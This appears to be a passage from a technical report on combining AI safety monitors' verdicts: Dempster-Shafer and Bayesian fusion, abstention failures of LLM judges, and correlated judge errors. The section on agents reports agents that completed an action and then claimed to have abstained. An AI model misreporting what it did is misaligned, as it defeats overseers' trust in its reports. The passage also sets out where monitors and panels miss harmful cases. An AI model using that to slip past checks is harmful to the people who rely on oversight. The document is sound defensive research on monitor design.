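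Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, accepts the conclusion that the tumour is certain if both doctors are reliable and independent, but not if they are only partly reliable. Daniel also considers a third possibility, that the doctors are good but their opinions were badly translated into masses. Separating these cases seems right. In Daniel's version of the example, the doctors leave 0.10 and 0.14 on the whole frame, a few other masses change slightly, and the tumour gets 0.013. Monitors are hardly ever in the first case because none is perfectly reliable, so an operator shouldn't use Dempster's rule on masses that leave no room for error.

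A common precaution is to reject the combined result whenever the conflict K exceeds some threshold. Dezert and Smarandache object that a threshold of 0.70 would accept a result at a conflict of 0.6999 and reject it at 0.7001, with no theory to justify the difference. Any cutoff treats nearly equal values differently, including the one in Chow's rule, but Chow's cutoff follows from the losses assigned to errors and reviews. K is not connected to those losses, and it can be high even when the sources agree. For example, two monitors that both put 0.5 on "harmful" and 0.5 on "safe" have a conflict of 0.5.

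Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tested Dempster's rule with an electronic circuit. They used a milder version of the example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. One half of the circuit sends nine times as much current through lamp A as through lamp C, and the other half does the same for lamps B and C. With both halves on, A and B each carry about 45% of the current and C carries 10%. They concluded that Dempster's rule is inconsistent with nature. But currents add, so the circuit could only produce an average. The doctors are trying to work out which one of three diseases the patient has, and nothing in the circuit corresponds to that unknown fact.

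### Other rules for the conflict

Several researchers kept Dempster's multiplication but changed what happens to the conflict. Florea, Dezert and colleagues, in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, set out the main options:

- Smets leaves the conflict on the empty set, as a sign that the truth may lie outside the list of possibilities.
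- Yager moves it to the whole frame, so it becomes ignorance.
- Dubois and Prade assume that at least one of two conflicting sources is right. If one supports meningitis and the other concussion, the mass goes to "meningitis or concussion".
- Proportional redistribution, a rule from Smarandache and Dezert, returns each piece of conflict to the possibilities that caused it, in proportion to the masses they had.

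With Zadeh's original numbers, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the whole frame |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 on each other pair |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.49985 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | none |

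In the last row, the 0.9801 of conflict between meningitis and concussion splits evenly, because each had a mass of 0.99. The 0.0099 between meningitis and the tumour splits 99 to 1, as does the 0.0099 between concussion and the tumour.

All four results look more sensible than concluding that the tumour is certain, but each rule has a drawback. With Smets's rule, the operator has to remove the mass on the empty set and rescale to get a probability, which makes the tumour certain again. The mass on the empty set also can never shrink as more sources are combined, because the intersection of the empty set with any other set is empty.

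Under Yager's rule, the result depends on the order in which the sources are combined. Suppose that A and C each put a mass of 0.8 on "harmful", B puts 0.6 on "safe", and all three leave the rest of their mass on the whole frame. Combining A with B first and then adding C gives a belief in harm of 0.77. Combining A with C first and then adding B gives 0.38. Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same two results, because it coincides with Yager's when there are only two possibilities. Proportional redistribution gives 0.84 in the first order and 0.74 in the second. Dempster's rule gives 0.91 in either order.

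Florea and colleagues describe a fairly simple remedy, which they call quasi-associativity. The software stores the products without redistributing the conflict, combines each new source with them, and redistributes only at the end. This is easy when all the monitors report on the same case at the same time. It is harder when a system makes decisions as verdicts arrive, because each decision depends on an intermediate result that the next verdict will replace.

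A less obvious cost is that three of these rules mishandle the base rate. If the base rate is 1% and A raises a single flag with a mass of 0.8 on "harmful", equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability of harm should be 4.8%. Dempster's rule gives this value, as does Smets's rule after rescaling. Proportional redistribution gives 36% because it divides the conflict almost evenly between the base rate and the flag. Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule give a belief in harm of 1% and leave 79% undecided. Discarding the conflict, which looks reckless in Zadeh's example, is also the step that makes Dempster's rule agree with Bayes' theorem.

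The alternatives do better when sources arrive one after another and an early pair has excluded too much. Dezert and Smarandache give an example with possibilities X, Y and Z:

| Source | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

After two sources, Dempster's rule assigns all the mass to X. The third source gives X no support, so the conflict is total and the rule is undefined. Smets's rule puts all the mass on the empty set, and no later source can change that. Proportional redistribution gives X 0.28, Y 0.55 and Z 0.18, and a fourth source can still change these values.

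Florea and colleagues also compared rules on a simulated task, identifying one of 135 possible targets from 25 military sensor reports, about 30% of which were false alarms. Dempster's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule, proportional redistribution and another new rule all identified the right target. Dempster's rule gave it nearly all the probability, while the other three gave a substantial share to a target that differed from it in only one feature. Florea and colleagues consider these less certain results an advantage. A single simulated sequence can't show whether they are, because that depends on how often the near-certain answers are wrong.

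### The source that drops out

A defender of Dempster's rule can respond to Zadeh by advising people not to use it when K is high. Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster’s Rule of Combination*, built an example that this advice doesn't cover, because K can be as low as they like. With the three diseases as the possibilities, the masses are:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
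| Meningitis | a | 0 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 1 − a | b₁ |
| Tumour | 0 | 1 − b₁ − b₂ |
| Whole frame | 0 | b₂ |

Dempster's rule then works as follows:

1. Meningitis overlaps with two of source 2's sets, "meningitis or concussion" and the whole frame. Its product is a × (b₁ + b₂).
2. "Meningitis or concussion" overlaps with the same two sets and gets (1 − a) × (b₁ + b₂).
3. Source 2's mass on the tumour contradicts everything in source 1, so K = 1 − b₁ − b₂.
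4. The rule divides by 1 − K, which is b₁ + b₂. That leaves a on meningitis and 1 − a on "meningitis or concussion".

These are source 1's original masses. Source 2 has no effect on the result, even though it was informative, and this holds for almost any values of b₁ and b₂. If a is 0.6, the result is 0.6 and 0.4 whether source 2 assigns 0.1 or 0.9 to the tumour. Tchamova and Dezert call this dictatorial power and consider it a more serious flaw than the one in Zadeh's example, because high conflict can't explain it.

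Tchamova and Dezert also present the best defence they can think of. Source 1 gives the tumour a plausibility of zero, so anyone who fully trusts source 1 must rule out the tumour. The frame then contains only meningitis and concussion, and all of source 2's remaining mass lies on "meningitis or concussion". Source 2 therefore amounts to an abstention, which doesn't change the combined result. Tchamova and Dezert reject this defence because it treats source 1's partial knowledge as absolute truth and adjusts source 2 to fit.

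Xu and colleagues accept the defence. Source 1 excludes the tumour, and source 2 provides no evidence that separates meningitis from concussion, so the choice between those two depends only on source 1. They say that the result is rational if both sources are fully reliable, and that anyone who doubts their reliability should discount the sources before combining them.

The numbers support them. This is the same kind of zero as in Zadeh's example, and discounting source 1 by 10% is enough to make source 2 count again:

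| Source 2's mass on the tumour | K before discounting | Tumour, Dempster's rule | Tumour, source 1 discounted by 10% | Tumour, proportional redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The example still shows that a low K doesn't prove that every monitor has influenced the result. An operator should also check whether any monitor has assigned zero plausibility to a possibility, especially one it could never have reported.

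### Who proposes the remedies

Many of the critics offer a replacement. Dezert and Smarandache promote their own theory, and Florea and colleagues introduce two new rules. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) uses Zadeh's example to recommend a rule that gives 0.4999 to each of the favoured possibilities. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls the example a critical failure of Dempster-Shafer theory and proposes possibility theory instead. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024) uses the low-conflict example as the benchmark for another method. The defenders have interests too, since Daniel has designed a combination rule and Xu and colleagues favour their own Evidential Reasoning rule, which extends Dempster's to sources that aren't fully reliable.

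This weakens the examples as tests, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong. Zadeh's patient is imaginary and has no true diagnosis, so a new rule "solves" the example by producing the answer its designers find intuitive. A real test would collect many cases in which two sources disagreed in this way and count how often each possibility was true.

*On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a 2012 paper by Dezert, Wang and Tchamova, takes a more moderate position, arguing that Dempster's rule suits only certain kinds of situation and that researchers have yet to identify these clearly. The calculations above suggest that, at least, the sources must be independent and their masses must include a realistic allowance for error.

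### When the only possibilities are harmful and safe

Most of the monitors in earlier sections choose between just two possibilities, so there is no third one that could win unexpectedly, as in Zadeh's example. The monitors' likelihood ratios multiply, so if two ratios both favour harm, their product favours it at least as strongly as either does alone.

Vetoes still occur when the only possibilities are "safe" and "harmful". A monitor that puts a mass of 1 on "safe" reduces the plausibility of harm to zero, and no number of less certain flags can raise it. The low-conflict example also becomes a veto, because excluding one of two possibilities leaves only the other. If one monitor puts 1 on "safe" and another puts 1 on "harmful", K is 1 and the rule divides zero by zero. The software needs a separate instruction for this case, and escalation is the obvious one. Bayesian fusion has the same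 two problems when a table of verdict rates contains zeros.

An operator may want a veto, for example to let any single flag stop a case, but it should be a deliberate choice. Replacing a mass of 1 with 0.999 avoids the division by zero, but one monitor can still overrule the others. Suppose two monitors each flag a case with a mass of 0.8, which together give a likelihood ratio of 25. A third clears it with a mass of 0.999, which gives a ratio of 1 to 1,000. The combined evidence then favours safety by 40 to 1.

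Calibration data rarely justify so much confidence. Suppose the third monitor cleared none of 50 harmful calibration cases and clears 85% of safe ones. With the Bayesian correction for small samples, its estimated rate of clearing harmful cases is 1 in 52, so its "clear" verdict assigns a mass of 0.977 to "safe". The three verdicts then combine to a ratio of 0.57, which means the flags and the "clear" verdict nearly cancel out.

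## Experiments on whether AI judges report ignorance, and whether panels preserve it

All three fusion schemes rely on monitors that abstain when they should. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that AI judges often give a definite answer when the evidence is mixed or missing, even when their instructions include a label for that situation. A panel doesn't reliably fix this, because a majority vote can discard the verdict of the one judge that declined to take a side.

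### Taking sides on mixed evidence

Xu's study of fact-checking judges measures the problem most directly. Each judge received a claim with the relevant evidence and chose one of four labels: "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The 285 claims came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Its labels classed the evidence as conflicting for 150 claims, insufficient for 35 and one-sided for 100.

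Xu tested a majority-vote panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and then four newer judges individually. The table shows how often they answered "supports" or "refutes" when neither label was correct.

| Judge | Conflicting evidence | Conflicting evidence, neutral wording | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | not tested | 17% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20% |
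| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 29% |

The first and last columns come from a prompt that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. It included a list of four situations that call for the label, an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". The neutral prompt only named the four labels and briefly explained each. An operator who writes a short prompt with an "unsure" option will probably see rates closer to the middle column.

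The panel took a side on 113 claims and was wrong on 35. In 34 of those 35, the right answer was to take no side. The sample deliberately contains many such claims, but the panel almost never confused "supports" with "refutes". It also sometimes failed to take a side when it should have, labelling 17 of the 100 one-sided claims "conflicting".

The panel also rarely confused the two reasons for abstaining. When it declined to take a side, it gave the right reason 116 times out of 122 on conflicting evidence and 24 times out of 29 on insufficient evidence. It took a side about equally often in both situations, although with only 35 insufficient-evidence claims, the true rate for them could be from 8% to 33%. The prompt may also have narrowed the gap between the two rates, since all its examples concerned conflicting evidence. On a second dataset, which Xu built by joining contradictory sentences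 from Wikipedia revisions, three of the four newer judges took a side more often on insufficient evidence than on conflicting evidence. Some of those contradictions may involve outdated facts, which a judge should resolve in favour of the later version.

These rates depend on the accuracy of the dataset's labels. Two reviewers independently relabelled 20 claims and agreed on only 10. One labelled three claims conflicting, and the other gave that label to two different claims. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements. The judges received the evidence in advance, so the study doesn't cover monitors that have to find it themselves.

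Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts differed on 22% of the claims. Verdict rates may therefore need to be measured again when the host changes, as well as when the prompt changes.

### The outvoted judge

The panel took a side on 28 conflicting claims, and Xu had all three judges' votes for 27 of them. On 14 of those, all three judges chose the same side. On the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

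No fusion rule can recover the conflict in the 14 unanimous cases from the labels alone, because none of the labels indicates it. In the other 13 cases, at least one label indicated the conflict, but it was lost when the panel's verdict was decided by majority. Unanimity is weaker evidence when judges share errors, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth only about two independent votes.

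Xu tried a rule under which a single "conflicting" vote prevents the panel from taking a side. The panel's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 89.3% on conflicting claims but fell from 78% to 67% on one-sided claims. In this sample, the rule stopped the panel from wrongly taking a side 13 times but lost 11 correct answers.

The trade-off looks much worse when conflicting claims are less common. In the part of AVeriTeC that supplied most of the other claims, 38 of 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are one-sided. If the panel's rates stayed the same, the rule would prevent about 3 wrong commitments there but lose about 47 correct answers.

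A Bayesian rule can treat the dissenting vote as evidence instead of ignoring it or giving it a veto. A judge dissented in 13 of the 28 cases where the panel wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim, and in 11 of the 78 where it correctly took a side on a one-sided claim. The dissent therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 in favour of conflict. With the 500-claim mix, a split panel's answer would have about a 7% chance of missing a conflict, so sending the answer to a person is worthwhile only if such an error is at least about fifteen times as bad as having to do a review.

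### Why confidence doesn't reveal the problem

Selective classification normally handles doubtful verdicts by requiring a minimum confidence. In Xu's study, the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it correctly answered a one-sided claim. A threshold of 0.90 reduced these errors from 28 to 16, but also reduced the correct answers from 78 to 65.

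The panel's confidence was fairly well calibrated on one-sided claims, with an average error of 0.07. It indicated how likely the chosen side was to be right, assuming one side was, but carried much less information about whether the panel should have chosen a side at all. In the face-mask example, the panel answered "refutes" with a confidence of 0.96, so the answer would have passed even a threshold of 0.95.

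In a separate step, Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the panel's models, divide each claim into parts and check whether the evidence for each part was mixed. Adding this check to the confidence score raised the AUROC for detecting conflicting claims from 0.69 to 0.78. But the check missed 15 of the 28 wrong commitments and wrongly flagged 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. As a filter, it did not reliably improve on a confidence threshold with the same coverage.

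Xu then tested whether the judges could detect the conflicts they had failed to report. In a new conversation, Xu showed each judge only the claim and the evidence, and asked it whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quoted passage for each. The test counted only if a judge found conflict in at least 70% of the claims it had labelled "conflicting", and in fewer than half of the one-sided claims it had answered correctly.

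GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met these conditions. Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had taken a side, and Sonnet did so in 28 of 45. They reported conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had answered correctly. The other two judges failed the 70% condition, so the test is inconclusive for them.

The new question directed the two judges' attention to the conflict, so the result shows that they could find it, not that they had found it when they gave their verdicts. In a second, more direct experiment, Xu had each judge list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Terra then took a side in 27 cases where the evidence conflicted, and in 18 of them it had listed evidence against that side. Sonnet had done so in 23 of 33 cases.

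Making the list also reduced the errors for some judges, though not always by making them better at telling conflicting claims from one-sided ones. Terra's rate of taking sides on conflicting claims fell from 29% to 18%, but the share of one-sided claims that it wrongly labelled "conflicting" rose from 9% to 20%. For gpt-oss-120b, the error rate fell from 48% to 39% without a similar rise in wrong "conflicting" labels. Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

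An operator could instead use the separate question as an extra monitor. Terra answered "yes" about nine times as often on conflicting claims where it had taken a side as on one-sided claims it had answered correctly, so its "yes" is stronger evidence of conflict than a dissenting vote from Xu's panel.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its next word are a less promising measure of confidence. Xu recorded them for 279 verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, and the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 99.998%. The judge writes its reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning has already determined the answer. Software that uses these probabilities to measure confidence will record near-certainty every time.

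### Tests on other kinds of question

The problem extends beyond fact-checking. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as one that asks what dose of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight. A language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

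The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer and almost never on a set of medical questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. Xu similarly found judges that listed opposing evidence and then ignored it.

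All the models in that study are now old, but newer work has found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning versions of models such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1 tended to abstain less well than their ordinary versions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher levels of reasoning effort. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that giving a judge more time to reason will make it more likely to abstain.

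*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on questions that combine text and images. An extremely strong instruction to abstain raised the score on unanswerable questions from 1% to 41%. The paper concludes that the models have signs of uncertainty but suppress them. The increase supports this conclusion only if the instruction didn't also make the models refuse many answerable questions, and the paper reports a trade-off between abstention and accuracy.

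Among the newest models, one can recall more facts than another and still be worse at declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of both factual recall and correct abstention. In the current results from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score and answers 79% of questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate.

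### Agents that see the warning and continue

Liu and colleagues studied abstention in agents that act through software tools. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

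On average, the 17 models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those they should not. Scores on complete pairs varied with the reason for holding back. They averaged 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool and 28% when it found conflicting evidence, the lowest of the eight categories. Similarly, the six models in the robot study abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an absent object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. Both results suggest that models detect that something is missing more easily than that they have no basis for choosing between options.

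Many agents had the information they needed to stop. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned it. In one example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

What an agent said also did not always match what it did. In 18% of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but never said that it was declining. In 2.6%, it completed the action and then claimed to have abstained. Monitoring software that reads only the final message would record both kinds of case incorrectly.

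### Abstaining when the answer is available

Some systems make the opposite mistake and report ignorance when they have enough evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed 293 claims through a fact-checking system built on a small language model. The system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence should have settled. For 33 of them, the judge had received all the evidence that human annotators considered necessary.

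The judge itself abstained in only 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18, it chose a side, but the software replaced its verdict with an abstention because the verdict failed an automatic check, such as the requirement that at least one passage clearly support it. On the AVeriTeC claims, these checks lowered accuracy by six percentage points. An operator who logs only the final abstention would blame the judge or the search for errors that the checks caused.

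Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured both mistakes on 5,314 legal questions. Each asked which of several holdings, or legal conclusions, a court had cited a case for. Demir added the option "none of these" to every question and removed the right holding from 1,670 of them. Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670. Four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30% to 61%.

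Jev, a decision model, abstained most often, but its abstentions were less informative than those of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev abstained on 70% of the questions without a right answer and 26% of those with one, so its abstention has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of there being no right answer. Gemini abstained on 62% and 4% respectively, which gives a ratio of about 15. A fusion rule should therefore give Gemini's abstentions much more weight.

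Demir also tested accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model agreed with it. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The 12.7% excludes referrals where the right answer was missing, which Demir counted as correct, so people would have to review more questions than that.

### What the fusion rule receives

Suppose monitor C in the running example clears 60% of the cases on which it should abstain, which is close to the rates under Xu's neutral prompt. It should abstain on 40 of every 100 harmful cases, so it clears 24 of those 40, in addition to the 10 it already cleared.

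For Bayesian fusion, the verdicts on this case may become a flag from A and clears from B and C. With C's old table of verdict rates, the probability of harm is then 0.5%, compared with 13.9% if C had abstained. Measuring C's verdict rates again corrects the table but raises the probability only to 1.5%. That figure is right on average for cases with these three verdicts, but the fusion rule can no longer separate C's real clears from those that replaced abstentions. An operator who would have stopped the case at 13.9% therefore lets it through.

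In Dempster-Shafer combination, an abstention from C would leave A's flag unchanged, with 0.8 on "harmful" and 0.2 on the whole frame. If C clears the case instead of abstaining, with a mass of 0.6 on "safe", the belief in harm falls to 0.615, as it did earlier when B cleared the case. If the software sets C's mass on "safe" to 0.99998, the probability it read for the verdict word, the belief in harm falls below 0.0001.

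For selective classification, C's usual performance figures improve:

| | C abstains when it should | C clears 60% of those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89.7% | 95.9% |
| Selective risk | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Harmful cases cleared, out of 100 | 10 | 34 |

Selective risk falls slightly because most of the extra cases C clears are safe, so C gets them right by luck. A certificate for the overall error rate would therefore not detect the change, even though C clears more than three times as many harmful cases. A separate limit on the error rate among the harmful cases that C answers would detect it, because that rate rises from 17% to 40%.

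## Experiments on monitors that make the same mistakes

Monitors that tend to be wrong about the same cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent monitors. In experiments with language-model judges, panels of 9, 21 and 32 judges provided only as much evidence as two or three independent votes, by the usual measure. A fusion rule that doesn't account for these shared errors counts some evidence more than once.

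### One flag counted twice

Suppose an operator adds a fourth monitor, D, that is a copy of A. D flags every case that A flags, so its flag adds no evidence. The product rule still multiplies the odds by 14 for each flag, or by 196 in total. With a base rate of 1%, this raises the probability of harm from 12.4% with one flag to 66.4% with two. Dempster's rule also counts the evidence twice, combining two masses of 0.8 on "harmful" into a mass of 0.96.

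Even a moderate correlation between two monitors' flags removes most of the second flag's value as evidence. Suppose D is a separate monitor with the same verdict rates as A, and their flags have a correlation of 0.39 among harmful cases and also among safe ones. A correlation of 0 means the flags are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide. The two monitors then both flag the same case in 57% of harmful cases and 2.1% of safe ones, compared with 49% and 0.25% if they were independent. The joint likelihood ratio is 27, so adding D's flag to A's doesn't quite double the odds that a case is harmful.

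Most of that loss comes from shared false alarms, which are fairly easy to measure because safe cases are plentiful. Among 9,900 safe cases, A and D would both flag about 25 if they were independent and about 208 with this correlation. An operator who finds the larger number can use the measured joint false-alarm rate instead of multiplying the two monitors' separate rates.

### The cautious rule

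Operators often know that two monitors overlap but not by how much. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) introduced the cautious rule for this situation. Dempster's rule requires distinct bodies of evidence (roughly, no item of evidence is counted twice), but the cautious rule does not.

A's flag leaves a doubt of 0.2, the mass on the whole frame. When two monitors flag the same case, Dempster's rule multiplies their doubts, so two copies of A leave a doubt of 0.04 and a mass of 0.96 on "harmful". The cautious rule keeps the smaller doubt instead, which is still 0.2, so the mass on "harmful" stays at 0.8 however many copies of A flag the case. If A flags the case and B clears it, their doubts concern different conclusions and can't be compared, so the cautious rule gives the same belief in harm as Dempster's rule, 0.615.

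When two monitors' evidence partly overlaps, the cautious rule counts the shared part once but loses some of the rest. Suppose the shared evidence alone would leave a doubt of 0.5, the first monitor's separate evidence would leave 0.4, and the second's would leave 0.8. The monitors then report doubts of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Counting every piece of evidence once would give a combined doubt of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dempster's rule gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 because it counts the shared evidence twice, while the cautious rule gives 0.2 because it leaves out the second monitor's separate evidence.

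The cautious rule understates the evidence most when the monitors are independent. Two independent flags with a mass of 0.8 each should combine to 0.96, or a likelihood ratio of 25, but the cautious rule leaves the mass at 0.8, or a ratio of 5. At a base rate of 1%, the probability of harm is then 4.8% instead of 20.2%. The operator from the earlier sections, who stops any case with odds of harm above 1 to 10, would let this case through.

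The rule also works only on mass functions that leave some mass on the whole frame. A base rate leaves none, so the operator should combine the monitors first and then use Dempster's rule to combine the result with the base rate.

### Counting each source once

A repeated report should usually count for more than one vote but less than two. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the exact weight for a simple model in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In the model, two sources each observe a hidden fact, sometimes wrongly, and each sends three noisy reports of what it observed. Each report is right 65% of the time. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

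At a dependence of 0.3, a source is right about 75% of the time and each report matches the source's observation about 80% of the time. All three reports say "true" in 38.7% of cases where the fact is true and 13.5% of cases where it is false. This gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9, compared with 1.9 for one report and 6.4 for three independent reports. More reports from this source could not raise the ratio above about 3, because the source itself is wrong a quarter of the time.

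The table gives the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as the equivalent number of independent reports. It also gives the mean squared error of three simple rules relative to the exact probability.

| Dependence | Exact weight | Error if every report counts fully | Error if only each source's first report counts | Error if each source's majority counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
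| 0 | 3.000 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Using each source's majority does well because two reports against one are worth exactly one report at any dependence below 1. The dissenting report cancels one of the other two. An operator could treat several similarly accurate monitors built on the same model as one source and count their majority once.

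Some developers instead tell the language model that combines the reports to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only each source's earliest report, and its effect depended on what the model did without it:

- Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already gave almost exactly the right probabilities. They followed the instruction perfectly, which increased their error by 0.044 at zero dependence. The harm shrank as dependence rose and disappeared at full dependence.
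- Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction increased its error by 0.030 at zero dependence and reduced it by 0.030 at full dependence.
- GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often just repeated the starting probability. The instruction reduced its error by 0.014 at zero dependence, although it rarely produced the answer that the instruction called for.

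For scale, 0.044 is about a third of the error that remains at zero dependence even with the exact probability. A milder note, which warned against both overcounting and undercounting, never increased any of these models' errors by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less at full dependence.

The prompts stated the monitors' exact reliability and dependence, which operators seldom know. With these figures, Opus and Sol both matched the exact probability in all 998 cases. When Shao and colleagues replaced the dependence figures with a verbal description, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. A capable model can therefore account for dependence when given the figures, but someone still has to measure how dependent the monitors are.

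### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this dependence for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The study used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

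On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of votes for a panel of k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges give 90% of the value for nine.

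The study measured how much the overlap reduced accuracy by simulating judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty but with independent votes. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time and the real majority was right 72.0% of the time, a shortfall of 22 points. On the other two datasets, the shortfalls were 14.0 and 7.6 points.

Unanimous verdicts were also much less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. With independent errors, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

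Shared difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, accounts for only a small part of the overlap in the judges' errors. The study deliberately included items on which people disagreed, but when it shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06.

Better weighting helped little. Neither weighting judges by their accuracy nor using Dawid and Skene's method closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset. A scheme based on the judges' correlations closed 20.6% on an additional dataset of preference judgments but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

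Using judges from different companies is also not enough to prevent shared mistakes. The three most correlated pairs all paired judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found that errors overlapped to a similar degree, but unanimous verdicts were much more reliable. Seven models, with three prompts each, checked whether product descriptions supported stated facts, such as a laptop stand's colour. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes (21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36)). Yet an expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts found none that needed changing, which puts the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. The task was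 probably easier, and the audit covered only cases where the panel agreed with the dataset's original label. Still, the contrast shows that the effective number of votes measures how much errors overlap, not how often a unanimous panel is right.

The number of votes a panel is worth also depends on how it is measured. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on 1,000 items from each of the same three sources. When they counted only whether answers were right or wrong, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. When they compared how the judges' votes and people's labels were divided among the possible answers, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. A third measure, of how varied the judges' deviations were, gave 4.2 to 6.5.

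None of these numbers should be used as an exponent in the product rule. For A and D, with a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 1.44 effective votes. Raising A's ratio of 14 to that power would give 45, but the ratio calculated from the joint verdict rates was 27.

Choosing panel members for their differences can improve accuracy somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised the variety measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the new members ranked only 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy. Because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, the gains may be smaller on new items.

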